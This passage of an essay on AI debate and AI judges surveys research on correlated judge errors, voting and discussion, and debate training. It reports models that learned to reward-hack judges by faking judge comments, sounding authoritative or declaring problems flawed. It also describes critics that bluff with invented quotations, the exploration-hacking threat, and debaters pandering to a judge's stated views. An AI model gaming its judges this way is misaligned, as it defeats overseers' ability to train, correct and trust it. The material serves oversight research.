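An obvious remedy is to choose judges from different companies. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested how different such models are by comparing the answers of more than 350 models. In one set of four-option questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. In another set, where most questions had ten options, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

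Models from the same company, or with the same underlying design, shared more mistakes. So did more accurate models, even after the researchers accounted for company and design. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found the same trend with a different measure in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. They compared over 100 models with openly available weights and found that more capable models made mistakes more like those of other developers' models. This may be because better models have stopped making careless mistakes, which vary from model to model, and are left with mistakes that come from widely shared text.

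Shared mistakes distort how a judge scores other models. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for marking the others. This judge overestimated models less accurate than itself because it marked an answer correct whenever both had made the same mistake. It underestimated more accurate models because it marked their correct answers wrong on questions it had got wrong itself. In AI debate the judge is often the weaker model, so a second judge that makes the same mistakes would not help a debater who is right where the first judge is wrong.

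Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, calculated how much the remedy can achieve. If two judges accept a false claim with probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂, and their errors have correlation *r*, they both accept it with probability

*p*₁*p*₂ + *r* × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

Suppose two judges each accept 25% of false claims. If the correlation between their errors is 0.36, both accept 13% of false claims. Reducing the correlation to 0.26 lowers this to 11%. If the correlation stays at 0.36 but each judge accepts only 20% of false claims, both accept under 10%.

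The experiments gave similar results. Gorbett and colleagues used probes, which read a verdict from a model's internal activations instead of its written answer. With one kind of probe, choosing two models from different families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. When the researchers used written answers and corrected for the models' tendency to say yes, up to 37% of the claims that both models accepted were false.

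They also found a way to detect some of these shared mistakes without an answer key. Each model separately judges a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72". If two models both accept both claims, they must share a mistake. But if both accept "more" and reject "less", they are consistent and wrong, and the method can't distinguish this from a correct verdict. A judge trained to be consistent would mostly make this second kind of mistake.

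Building a judge differently may not help much either. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared three ordinary language models with Jev, a model that gives a probability for each permitted verdict and writes no explanation. On 84 of Jev's most confident mistakes in rating essays, dialogues and other texts, the three language models repeated Jev's wrong verdict 96.0% of the time, compared with about 50% if their mistakes had been independent. For a second model of Jev's kind, the figure was 86.5%. No typical jury of these judges was reliably better than its most accurate member.

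Some of these mistakes may be errors in the answer key. Of Jev's 72 confident mistakes on texts that several people had rated, 62 were on texts the raters disagreed about. The raters may also have followed conventions that nobody gave to the models. If so, the judges all lacked the same information about how people would mark an essay, even though they were not all wrong about its quality.

### Why discussion may leave accuracy unchanged

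Judges that don't all make the same mistake might correct one another by talking. But *Debate or Vote* found that most of the benefit of group discussion came from voting, and it offers a mathematical explanation of why talking adds so little.

An urn illustrates the idea. It holds three red balls and two blue ones, and red stands for the right answer. Someone draws a ball at random, then returns it with another of the same colour. There is a 60% chance that the urn now has four red balls out of six, and a 40% chance that it has three out of six. The expected share of red is

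0.6 × 4/6 + 0.4 × 3/6 = 0.6,

which is what it was before. Any one series of draws may drift towards red or blue, but the expected share never changes. Mathematicians call such a process a martingale.

In the paper's model of discussion, each AI has an urn of this kind. It draws a ball at random from its urn to choose an answer, reads the other AIs' answers, and adds a ball for each. If every AI reads every answer, they all add the same balls, so their beliefs become more alike with each round without becoming more accurate on average.

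This result assumes that the other models, on average, assign the right answer the same probability as the model reading their answers does, and that models count answers without weighing the arguments for them. A model that could tell a sound proof from a flawed one would more often move towards the truth, and the theorem would not apply to it. Because the theorem assumes that arguments make no difference, experiments have to show whether that is true of real discussions.

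In the paper's experiments, the average accuracy of five small models stayed nearly flat from round to round, and the accuracy of their vote could fall. A vote among five copies of one model was right 76.9% of the time without discussion, and 70.5% of the time after five rounds in which each copy read all the others' answers. This is probably because discussion made the copies' mistakes more alike, so fewer of them cancelled out in the vote.

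In another version, any model that gave the right answer had to keep it. The vote was then right about 83% of the time after five rounds, but this version requires an answer key. When the researchers instead had models keep any answer that matched the majority's, accuracy after five rounds was 75.2%, which was better than ordinary discussion but no better than voting at the start.

Discussion can make AI judges less accurate even when they have an answer key. In *SLMJURY*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) gave small models a reference answer and asked whether a student's solution was correct. Letting three judges criticise one another's verdicts lowered accuracy in every arrangement tested. A vote of three without discussion raised accuracy by only 0.06 percentage points.

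### When a minority is right

In the urn model, it makes no difference whether an answer is true. Carro and colleagues tested whether it makes a difference to real judges by having panels of three or seven discuss a debate they had all read. As in their tests of single judges, they gave each judge a true or false general belief in its instructions. Judges with true beliefs had a majority of one in half the panels, and judges with false beliefs had a majority of one in the other half.

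When panels made up of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, their accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. The loss came from panels in which most judges had started with the true belief; those panels' accuracy fell from 92.6% to 81.9%. When judges discussed without having to agree, accuracy barely changed.

Judges in the minority changed their answers much more often than judges in the majority. In panels of three copies, 25.1% of minority judges did so during an ordinary discussion, compared with 8.2% of majority judges. When the panel had to agree, the figures were 53.8% and 5.1%. If judges had simply followed the majority, correct and incorrect minority judges would have changed their answers equally often. The table shows what happened when the panels did not have to agree.

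| Panel | Right minority judges who gave up their answer | Wrong minority judges who gave up theirs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Three copies of one model | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| Seven copies of one model | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| Three varied judges | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| Seven varied judges | 11.1% | 27.8% |

In panels of copies, correct answers were at a disadvantage. Irving and colleagues had hoped that refuting a lie would be easier than telling one, but these results don't support that hope. The pattern reversed in varied panels, and discussion raised the accuracy of seven varied judges from 58.3% to 64.3%. Variety had a statistically significant effect on which minorities gave way in panels of seven, but not in panels of three.

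Variety may not fully explain the varied panels' better results. These panels used five models and also gave the judges different personal backgrounds, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of the two. Some of the added models had also given up false beliefs more readily than Claude Sonnet 4 when they judged alone. Seven copies of one of those models might have done just as well, but nobody tested such a panel. The researchers also did not test whether varied judges would do better by voting without discussion.

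Human groups gained little from voting or discussion. When Carro and colleagues combined people's verdicts after a debate, a simple vote was right 62.5% of the time and a confidence-weighted vote 65.3%. Individuals in the larger sample had already reached 61.3%, so most of the improvement came from reading the debate. Among people who went on to discuss the question, accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after.

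### Independent lies

Scientists have long relied on agreement between imperfect sources. In 1966 the ecologist Richard Levins defended the use of mathematical models known to be false, writing that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies." A model of a fish population may assume that all the fish are identical, or that the water never changes temperature. If several models make different simplifications and still give the same result, that result probably does not depend on any of the simplifications.

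Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober objected that the models may agree because they share an assumption, as Ptolemy's and Copernicus's systems both assumed circular motion. Levins's method therefore needs models whose errors are independent, and the experiments on AI judges suggest that using judges with different companies, prompts or designs often does not make their errors independent.

Lopez-Paz (2026), in *Against All Likelihood*, develops a related idea from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who held that an objective fact stays the same under every relevant change of perspective. In Einstein's theory, for example, two observers may measure different lengths for the same rod, but they agree about a particular combination of distance and time. Lopez-Paz thinks that language models need a test of this kind because they learn which statements are common, and a common statement may be false. If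 the claim that Berlin is the capital of France appeared often enough in a model's training text, the model would assign it a high probability. A person would want to hear it from teachers, newspapers and encyclopedias before believing it.

A second medical opinion, another of Lopez-Paz's examples, is a good test if the second doctor could have reached a different conclusion, but a poor one if both doctors learned the same mistake from the same textbook. So the method depends on which changes of perspective people try, and Lopez-Paz follows Nozick in thinking that nobody can list the relevant ones in advance. Scientists discover them gradually, along with the facts.

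Nietzsche would agree that objectivity requires the ability to change perspective. But Nozick's test keeps only what stays the same across perspectives and treats what varies as a product of the observer's position. Nietzsche wants to use the differences too, as the councillor did when she went back to the treasurer's figures because she was worried as a parent.

The two approaches can work together if the evidence can be examined again. At Gordon Creek, the first archaeologist to call the object beside the woman's skeleton a hunting weapon would have been in the minority and would have lost a vote. But her colleagues could have re-examined the object, and a correct description should have held up whatever they had expected to find.

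A developer can use disagreement among AI judges in the same way, to decide which verdicts to check. On Kohli's first test, the panel was right on 91% of the questions on which all nine judges agreed and on 63% of the others. If she could check only some of the verdicts, she would do well to start with the split ones. If she checked only those, she would still miss the 29 questions on which all nine judges gave the same wrong answer.

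## What happens when models are trained to win

Nine AI judges all gave the same wrong answer on each of 29 test questions. The damage was limited because the researchers only counted the mistakes. If a developer had used the same judges to train a model, the training would have rewarded the model for giving those wrong answers.

In debate training, two models argue and a judge gives a verdict, which becomes a reward. The training program then adjusts the models so they are more likely to repeat what they did in the debates they won, and the process starts again. The judge usually stays the same, while the debaters change in whatever way wins more often.

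### How a rare mistake takes over

Suppose a model gets 60% of its maths questions right, makes ordinary mistakes on 39%, and gets the last 1% wrong by relying on an impressive theorem that does not apply. A judge approves 90% of the correct answers, 10% of the ordinary mistakes and 95% of the answers that misuse the theorem. This judge is right 89% of the time, which is good enough for most purposes.

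Suppose, as a simplification, that each round of training multiplies the share of each kind of answer by its approval rate, then rescales the shares to total 100%.

| Rounds of training | Correct answers | Answers the judge approves |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 60% | 59% |
| 2 | 97% | 89% |
| 50 | 80% | 91% |
| 100 | 21% | 94% |
| 150 | 2% | 95% |

The first rounds of training help a lot because they remove the blunders almost at once. After that, training acts mainly on the gap between 90% and 95%, which favours the misused theorem. This can happen without the model intending to deceive anyone. Approval rises throughout, so a developer who could see only the last column would have no reason to stop training.

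Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, argues that this weakness is structural when a judge has no reference answer. Training models to win a judge's approval assumes that the judge's verdict depends on whether the answer is correct. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, summarises the problem by saying that a judge who sees a proposed answer scores how plausible it is. Zhou's experiments suppressed the models' reasoning, so a judge that worked through each problem might do better.

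### A fixed judge and a stronger model

*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported that judges became more accurate when models had trained to win debates, but not when the models had trained to persuade without an opponent. However, the judges could not read the texts being debated, and in that setting even untrained debaters can help.

Kenton and colleagues trained models on mathematics problems that the judge could read in full. The model in training was of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. On its own, the judge solved about two thirds of the problems. The model in training started slightly below that level and soon overtook it. The researchers chose the two models to create this gap.

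In the baseline runs, the model proposed a solution and the judge assessed it without a critic. Accuracy on problems outside the training set peaked at 72.6% and then fell, while the reward kept rising. The model learned to sound authoritative, rely on shortcuts and declare problems flawed. It also inserted fake comments from the judge or the critic. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained them. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial, although nobody was training the judge.

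With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. A model whose rewards came from the true answers reached 77.3%. The critic therefore recovered

(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) = 45%

of the difference between training on the judge's verdicts and training on the truth.

The researchers also measured the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. If a judge approves 63 of 70 correct solutions and 6 of 30 wrong ones, the correlation is 0.69. If it later approves 69 of the correct solutions and 24 of the wrong ones, it approves far more solutions overall, but the correlation falls to 0.33. In the experiment, the correlation fell steadily without a critic and held up for much longer with one.

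A gain of two percentage points is small, and it comes from three runs without a critic, four with one, and a single run with true answers. The steadier accuracy is more useful. Kenton and colleagues could find the baseline's peak only because they had an answer key. Without one, a developer would have seen the reward rise both before and after the peak, and might have kept training until the model was much worse. If accuracy levels off instead, training too long does less harm. But a developer would still need an answer key to find out whether accuracy levels off on a new kind of task.

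### Comparison without a critic

Kenton and colleagues also had the judge compare two solutions to the same problem and rewarded the one it preferred. They hoped seeing a correct solution would make the judge less likely to fall for a wrong one. Instead, the model learned to exploit the judge faster than when the judge saw one solution at a time, because the judge's preferences depended partly on things other than correctness. A rival answer gives the judge an alternative but does not identify the mistake in the first one, whereas Elasky and colleagues note that a critic can bring out evidence that an answer is wrong.

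Another experiment suggests why models learn to exploit judges so readily. When Kenton and colleagues used only a fifth of the training data, models gained reward on their training problems faster but became less accurate on new ones. Accuracy on new problems fell more for the model trained on true answers than for the one trained on the judge's verdicts. Their explanation is that a trick for fooling the judge works on almost any problem, while a mathematical skill helps with only some. If so, even a few problems on which the judge is easy to fool could teach a model to use such tricks everywhere.

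### Limits on the critic

The critic helped only because the researchers limited the length of its critiques. In early runs, critiques could be any length. The judge was biased towards long ones, so they grew longer, and the critic soon won on almost every problem. Kenton and colleagues explain in a separate post about the research that accuracy would collapse during training in these runs. The researchers then limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and penalised critics for exceeding the limit, though critics could still reason privately at any length.

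This stopped the collapse, but a critic may need more than 150 words to explain a subtle error. The researchers think debate training will probably produce judge hacking unless developers restrict the players. They also suspect that models trained hard against any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, will find its flaws unless something in the process prevents it.

Even under the word limits, the critic did not become honest. Its usual instructions were to act as an "honest broker" and confirm correct solutions, which it often did early in training. By the end it rarely conceded, and it behaved just like a critic told to attack. Its reward fell whenever the proposer's rose, and this incentive overrode the instructions. It pointed out steps the proposer had skipped, but also quibbled about the wording of problems and tried to impress the judge with bold type and capital letters.

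The researchers accept some of this because they plan to keep only the proposer's first answer after training. They compare the critic to a defence lawyer, who argues the client's case whether or not the client is guilty. On this view, a debate can contain lies and still be useful for training, as long as the proposer learns to give correct answers. It is less useful to someone who wants to learn the truth by reading the debates.

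Incentives could also override bad instructions. When the researchers told the proposer to give wrong answers, training brought its accuracy back to about the usual peak, apparently because solving the problem was an easier way to win than defending a mistake. This is a mild test, since a model with a dishonest goal from earlier training might be harder to correct than one told to give wrong answers.

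Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its verdict to fewer than fifty words. The critic often bluffed, for instance by inventing quotations, and easily swayed the judge. When the proposer could reply to the critic, the weakened judge became more reliable, and was nearly as accurate as the normal judge was without a reply. Elasky and colleagues had suggested that rebuttals might be useful in training even though they added nothing to untrained debates. This result supports that suggestion, but only for a weak judge, because rebuttals showed no benefit in early runs with the normal judge.

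The researchers also used the answer key to train a critic with two different rewards. The critic learned to classify solutions reasonably well when rewarded for doing so correctly, but improved only slowly when rewarded for persuading the judge of the correct verdict. The judge's verdicts may have been too erratic for the critic to learn from, or the judge may have changed them too rarely. In either case, a critic that can identify the correct verdict may be unable to persuade the judge of it.

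### A better proposer and a worse judge

Wells and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment at about the same time, with a proposer, a critic and a weaker judge. According to Kenton and colleagues, the proposer became more accurate, but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious criticisms, and this exploitation got worse as training continued.

A proposer can improve while its judge gets worse, because training depends on the difference between the rewards for correct and wrong answers. Suppose that 80% of the proposer's answers are correct. An aggressive critic persuades the judge to reject most answers, so the judge approves 40% of the correct ones and 10% of the wrong ones. The judge is then right only half the time, but a correct answer still receives four times as much reward as a wrong one on average. The proposer still has an incentive to be correct until the critic becomes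 so persuasive that correct and wrong answers receive about the same reward.

Kenton and colleagues attribute part of the contrast to the choice of problems. Wells and colleagues used easier problems, most of which their starting model could already solve, and restricted how long the model could reason. Kenton's problems left more to learn about both solving them and criticising solutions. The experiments also differed in several other ways, including the models and the training method, so we cannot tell from them which difference mattered.

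### What sets the pace

Kenton and colleagues write that reward hacking gets worse precisely when the judge is weaker than the model in training. If hacking depended on the gap between them, a developer could slow it by keeping the judge much stronger than the model. Wang tested this explanation against another, that the judge's quality matters regardless of which model it judges.

Wang trained two small models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on school-level word problems. Eight judges supplied the rewards in twelve pairings, all without a critic. The table shows the results for five of the pairings on 200 new problems.

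| Model in training | Judge | Correct answers, before and after | Answers the judge accepted, before and after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 billion | OLMo-2, 1 billion | 33%, 2% | 62%, 100% |
| 0.5 billion | Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 33%, 9% | 68%, 100% |
| 0.5 billion | Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 33%, 25% | 57%, 91% |
| 0.5 billion | Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 33%, 33% | 47%, 58% |
| 1.5 billion | Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 61%, 61% | 66%, 78% |

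None of the twelve pairings raised average accuracy by more than 4 percentage points at any stage. When Wang used the true answers as rewards, the larger model improved by 5.4 points, so the judges caused its lack of progress when it trained under them. The smaller model made no detectable progress even with the true answers.

Some of the wrong answers that fooled the judges looked ordinary. In one, the model correctly worked out that three people had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but gave the total as 31 instead of 41. The 7-billion-parameter judge accepted the answer.

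Because every judge accepted some wrong answers from the start, Wang measured how far training had used up the remaining room for error:

(share of wrong answers accepted now − share accepted at the start) / (1 − share accepted at the start).

For the last pairing in the table, the share rose from 22% to 54%, so the measure reached 0.32/0.78, or about 0.41.

One comparison is evidence against the idea that the gap between judge and model determines how quickly the judge is fooled. The 3-billion-parameter judge was about six times the size of the 0.5-billion-parameter model, while the 7-billion-parameter judge was about five times the size of the 1.5-billion-parameter model. The first judge also had the larger lead in skill, by Wang's measure. If a larger lead protected judges, the first should have taken at least as long to be fooled as the second. Instead, Wang estimates that it reached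 0.5 on the measure 3.5 times sooner. Across all the pairings, judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones at the start tended to be less fooled by the end (a rank correlation of −0.69).

Twelve pairings are too few to distinguish formally between the two explanations. In all but one, the judge was at least as large as the model being trained, whereas developers want debate for cases where the judge is weaker. Still, the results suggest that developers should measure how well a judge tells right answers from wrong ones, rather than rely on the judge being larger than the model it judges. Measuring this requires questions with known answers.

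### Steering towards the judge's mistakes

In debates that break a claim into smaller ones, the debaters help choose which claim reaches the judge. If the judge is wrong about only 1% of claims and a debater can steer towards any of 1,000, the judge will be wrong about ten of them on average, and a trained debater may learn to find those ten. The judge's average accuracy then matters less than its accuracy on the claims a dishonest debater can reach.

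Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) raise this problem in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols*. As Carro and colleagues describe their argument, systematic errors by the judge could let dishonest debaters win. They call for solutions and suggest that juries with varied members might help, because a trick that works on one judge may fail on another. They also predict that adding members to a jury won't correct its mistake if they all share the same bias.

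The paper leaves open how to use the jurors' confidence, how varied the jurors should be, whether they should talk to each other, and whether people and AI models should serve on the same jury. Carro's panel experiments, in which talking helped only varied panels, give some first answers. Confidence-weighted voting was the best group method for both people and AI judges. Adding varied AI judges to a human discussion did not improve people's accuracy significantly more than discussion among people alone. But the debaters in these experiments argued for assigned statements and were not trained against the panels, so the results describe how juries handle typical arguments, not arguments that a model has learned to use because they mislead juries.

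*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* proposes a remedy within the debate itself. At the start, one debater chooses a rule for rejecting questions that the judge would probably get wrong. The full rule would be too large to write down, so a saved copy of the debater, as in cross-examination, decides on each question separately. An honest debater could use this to keep the argument away from the judge's weak points. The proposal still assumes that the judge is wrong about only a small fraction of questions, and that someone knows which range of questions to measure this fraction over.

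### What a safety case has to assume

A safety case sets out the reasons and evidence for believing that people can safely use a system for a given purpose. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, work out what a developer would have to show in order to rely on debate training. They imagine an AI system that does research inside an AI company and could sabotage it, for example by producing false results. The developer would have to defend four claims:

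1. Training has brought the debaters close to the best possible play.
2. When debaters play that well, the system gives wrong answers in only a small fraction of cases.
3. That fraction stays small in use, because training continues.
4. The system cannot do unacceptable harm with so few errors.

One threat to the first claim is that a model might avoid trying a winning argument so that training never reinforces it. Buhl and colleagues call this exploration hacking. For example, a critic might never use a good objection, to keep people from learning about it. The developer would need evidence that the models are not passing up large rewards this way, and nobody yet knows how to get robust evidence. One suggestion is to hold the proposer fixed and keep training the critic. If the proposer's reward does not fall much, it probably wasn't hiding a weakness.

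Playing well leads to the truth only if the judge rewards the truth. Buhl and colleagues expect random mistakes to average out over training, so they mainly need a limit on systematic ones. In their plan, a model stands in for the human judge, so the developer has to show that people's judgments are close enough to the truth and that the model's are close enough to people's. Tests on mathematics could help show that people judge accurately, but people who judge mathematics well may judge open-ended research badly. Buhl and colleagues expect this to be one of the hardest parts of the argument.

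The safety case depends on both debaters playing as well as they can. In the experiments on mathematics, however, Kenton's team had to stop the critic from doing so, because its best strategy was to exploit the judge's preference for long critiques. With a judge like that, more thorough training would make the answers worse. Developers could make word limits part of the rules and look for the best play within them, but they would then need evidence that the judge has no other bias that debaters could exploit.

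The sketch also needs a protocol that can cope with obfuscated arguments, and its example is prover-estimator debate. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou trained language models to play this game on long texts with checkable answers. They carefully designed the rewards to fit the theory's assumptions but still encountered misaligned incentives. Buhl and colleagues do not think their sketch can yet support a strong safety argument, but they hope better techniques will change this.

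### Nietzsche on contests

Nietzsche considered what keeps a contest going long before he wrote the *Genealogy*. In "Homer's Contest", a short essay from 1872 that he never published, he argued that rivalry was central to Greek culture. He began with the poet Hesiod, who described two goddesses of strife. One drives people to war, while the other makes a potter envy a better potter and work harder.

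A contest like the potters' ends if one competitor becomes unbeatable. Nietzsche thought the Greeks originally banished outstanding citizens, a practice called ostracism, so that others could compete again. In his view, they wanted several geniuses at once, who would spur one another on and keep one another within bounds. He cites Miltiades, the general who defeated the Persians at Marathon, as a warning. That victory raised Miltiades above every rival, and he used his position to pursue a private grudge and died in disgrace.

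The early runs with unrestricted critics fit this account well. Once the critic won on almost every problem, the proposer received almost no reward whether its solution was right or wrong, so it had little to learn from. The word limit worked somewhat like ostracism, except that the critic stayed and lost only its advantage. Each rival's improvement also seemed to depend on the other. When Kenton and colleagues used a critic that did not learn during training, the results were no better than with no critic. They also cite contrary evidence from Gould and colleagues, who imitated training by selecting the best of several attempts. A critic helped there too, but optimising the critic added little.

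The parallel is weaker for the rivals themselves. Nietzsche's geniuses were different people, with their own gifts and ambitions, whereas in the experiments by Kenton and colleagues one model played both sides, and what it learned as critic also changed it as proposer. This self-play keeps the two sides roughly matched in ability, which helps prevent one from dominating. But if the model misapplies a theorem as proposer, it will probably make the same mistake as critic and fail to object. Separate models would need twice the memory, and they might still share mistakes learned from similar text.

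Nietzsche was also writing about excellence, and did not claim that a contest reveals the truth. He even tells a story in which a contest fails to reveal it. Someone asked a rival of Pericles, the Athenian statesman, which of them was the better wrestler. The rival replied that whenever he threw Pericles, Pericles denied having fallen and persuaded the people who saw it.

Debate training can produce progress of this kind. Kenton and colleagues tested whether their debaters were still learning by matching saved versions of the proposer against earlier and later versions of the critic. Both roles improved at first, and the results stabilized about 40% of the way through training. Such matches can show that a debater has become better at winning, but the researchers needed the answer key to tell whether its solutions were correct.

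## Questions of value, where no answer key exists

The councillor deciding whether to close the village school can look up the cost of the buses and the state of the roof. But people who agree on every figure may still disagree about whether closing the school is fair. Some think that sparing small children a long journey matters more than the money a closure would free for other schools, and others think the reverse. It isn't clear that any record or experiment could settle this, so checking the answer may be impossible even in principle. Nietzsche's *Genealogy* is mainly about questions of value.

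Researchers who test AI models on moral questions usually compare the models' answers with people's. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) made this comparison on 500 questions, but they warn that the majority view of their annotators is not moral ground truth. Philosophers disagree about whether moral ground truth exists at all.

### What would make a moral verdict correct?

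Moral realists think there are moral facts, so closing the school is fair or unfair whatever anybody thinks. An AI judge's verdict can therefore be true or false, and comparing arguments may bring it closer to the truth. Realism explains why we say that people who defended slavery were wrong, even where most people agreed with them. Realists find it harder to explain how a moral fact could influence a judge. We can ask what a witness would have said if the traffic light had been green, but it is hard to say what a judge would have thought if cruelty had been acceptable and everything else had stayed the same. A developer who accepts realism therefore has no obvious way to measure how reliable the judge is.

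Other philosophers deny that there are moral facts. J. L. Mackie argued in *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977) that moral codes differ because ways of life differ. People approve of monogamy, for instance, because they live monogamously. If Mackie is right, when a panel of judges calls the closure unfair, we learn only that its members share an attitude. Comparison could still expose a factual mistake or a contradiction in a judge's reasoning, but it could not bring the judge closer to a moral truth. Critics object that his view makes it hard to call the abolition of slavery an improvement rather than just a change we like. Hales points out that Nietzsche twice declares that there are no moral facts, yet elsewhere offers recipes for virtue.

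Constructivists think the correct answer is whatever a suitable procedure would produce. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls proposed that just principles are the ones people would choose if they did not know their own place in society. On this view, comparing answers would help make one of them correct. But the debaters arguing about the school are AI models, not the parents and taxpayers, so the judge's verdict is at best a prediction of what those people would accept under fair conditions. Constructivists also have to say which conditions are fair, for example how much weight to give children who are too young to speak for themselves, and that looks like another moral question.

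### Arguing against a stated view

*AI Debaters are More Persuasive* used questions of this kind and found that models persuade a judge more easily when they argue for what they believe. To find out what each model believed, the researchers asked it 300 questions, five times each, and took its most common answer to each question as its view. They then reworded the questions and kept only those on which no model changed its answer. In the main debates, every pair of models argued both sides of each question, with three turns of about 200 words each.

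The models tended to choose the side the judge would like when the researchers gave them a description of the judge that conflicted with their own views. For instance, a model that put duty above retribution might read that the judge was vindictive and approved of vigilantes. Without a description, the models rarely abandoned their views. The descriptions were false, and the judge's only instruction was to be objective.

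The paper takes the sincere debaters' advantage as evidence that lying is harder than refuting a lie, but the design allows another explanation. When two debaters share a view, the sincere one always defends it, so a judge that favors the same view will make sincerity look persuasive. When the debaters hold opposite views, either both are sincere or neither is. The judge seems to have favored certain views, because it chose the same side in about 85% of the debates on a question, regardless of who was arguing.

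The insincere arguments, which a second AI judge had rated clearer and more relevant, also gave more evidence and attacked the opponent more. The researchers suggest that such arguments may be more elaborate, as people's lies often are, though they doubt that the comparison with people applies to AI. A debater on an unpopular side may also just have more to explain. On a factual question, an answer key would show whether the judge was right to prefer the sincere side. On a question of value, the results fit both a realist's explanation, that the judge recognised the better answer, and one Mackie could give, that the judge and the debaters had similar attitudes.

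### What models agree on

Models that discuss moral dilemmas often agree, but their agreement depends heavily on the discussion's format. In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) had pairs of models drawn from GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash debate 1,000 posts for up to four rounds. The posts came from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. Sachdeva and van Nuenen chose posts that had divided the forum's members.

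When both models answered at the same time, they agreed immediately on 53% to 66% of the dilemmas and never agreed on 9% to 17%. GPT-4.1 changed its verdict in at most 3.1% of cases, while the other two models changed theirs in 28% to 41%. Models that came to agree with GPT-4.1 had therefore usually adopted its verdict. But when the models answered in turn, GPT-4.1 tended to follow whichever model answered first. It agreed with Claude in the first round nearly 90% of the time when Claude went first, and about 40% when GPT-4.1 went first.

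The models' reasons also became more alike. The overlap between the values the two models cited rose by 30% to 60% in debates that moved from disagreement to agreement, and by 6% to 17% in debates that never reached agreement. One model may have persuaded the other that those values mattered, or the other may have changed its verdict first and then adopted the first model's reasons to fit.

Discussion can change moral judgments even when no participant brings a different view. Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025), in *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, had two or three copies of a model discuss dilemmas in which someone must directly harm one person to help many. All six models they tested rated the harm more acceptable in a group than alone, although GPT-4.1 did so only in groups of three. Human groups shift in the same direction, apparently because they pay more attention to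 consequences. The reasons varied among the models, and GPT-4.1, for example, became more willing to break a moral rule when breaking it had the best results. The experiment could not show whether discussion had made the groups wiser or more callous.

A constructivist would have to decide which of these procedures was suitable, and the choice can determine whether there is any agreement. In *Narration-of-Thought* (2026), models representing different stakeholders reached full consensus in 6% of debates after three rounds of argument. When a moderator merged their objections into one proposal and made them vote yes or no, they reached consensus in 95%. The merged proposal met nearly all of their demands, so this may have been a real compromise, but the models also could no longer ask for something else.

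### Agreement that comes from training

Models learn from much of the same text, and companies train them towards similar aims, such as being helpful and honest. *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) warns that a discussion between models may only align positions that were "never meaningfully apart".

*Redundancy Is Not Independence* (Fadel, Fahs and colleagues, 2026) separated the effect of discussion from the model's own tendencies. The researchers gave 25 copies of a small model different occupations and opinions, with equal numbers for and against a position on abortion, climate policy, immigration or political ideology. Over ten rounds, each copy read other copies' arguments and restated its own. In a control condition, each copy reread only its own writing.

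Even alone, the copies lost an average of 44% of the original variance in their opinions. In groups they lost 70% to 86%, depending on who could read whose arguments. In 53 of 108 group discussions, every copy that still had an opinion ended on the same side. Opinions became stronger on average in 69 of the discussions, so the groups did not usually settle on a compromise. Copies that read no opposing arguments also drifted together, so a realist could not explain all of the convergence by saying that the better arguments won.

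Using different models can reveal some of this false agreement. In *Preserving Disagreement*, Sela (2026) had seven AI evaluators read a debate about housing policy. Each evaluator ranked three options according to an assigned value, such as safety, efficiency or simplicity. When one small model played every role, public housing won 23 of 25 trials. When different models played the roles, rent control won 15 of 35 trials, public housing 12 and deregulation 3, with 5 ties. Much of the original agreement must have come from the model rather than the merits of public housing.

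Sela also tested a question about child welfare. Intensive support for families won all 25 trials with one model and 32 of 35 with several models. This option gave each family more help than the alternatives, so it may have won because it was the better option. Agreement across different models is better evidence than agreement among copies of one model, but different models can still share a bias.

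Rival models may also have the same reasons for their verdicts. In the experiment by Machidon and colleagues, three leading models agreed with one another on the verdict 91% of the time, and the human annotators did so 88% of the time. When they judged an action wrong, people and models also chose from ten principles, including harm, honesty and promise-keeping, to explain why. The researchers divided the number of principles that two judges both chose by the number that at least one of them chose. This overlap averaged 0.69 between models, 0.42 between people, and 0.35 between a person and a model. People who condemn an action for different reasons give a councillor more to think about than models that all give the same reason.

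*Utility Engineering* (2025) found that models' preferences become more alike as the models become more capable, but *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) found that different companies' models weigh moral concerns differently, and that more capable models differ more from a sample of people. Models could be moving closer to one another while moving away from people. The second paper also suggests that developers' aims might affect moral verdicts, since dilemmas about loyalty often set it against honesty, which developers directly train models to value. If so, several models might advise someone to report a friend because their developers had all rewarded honesty.

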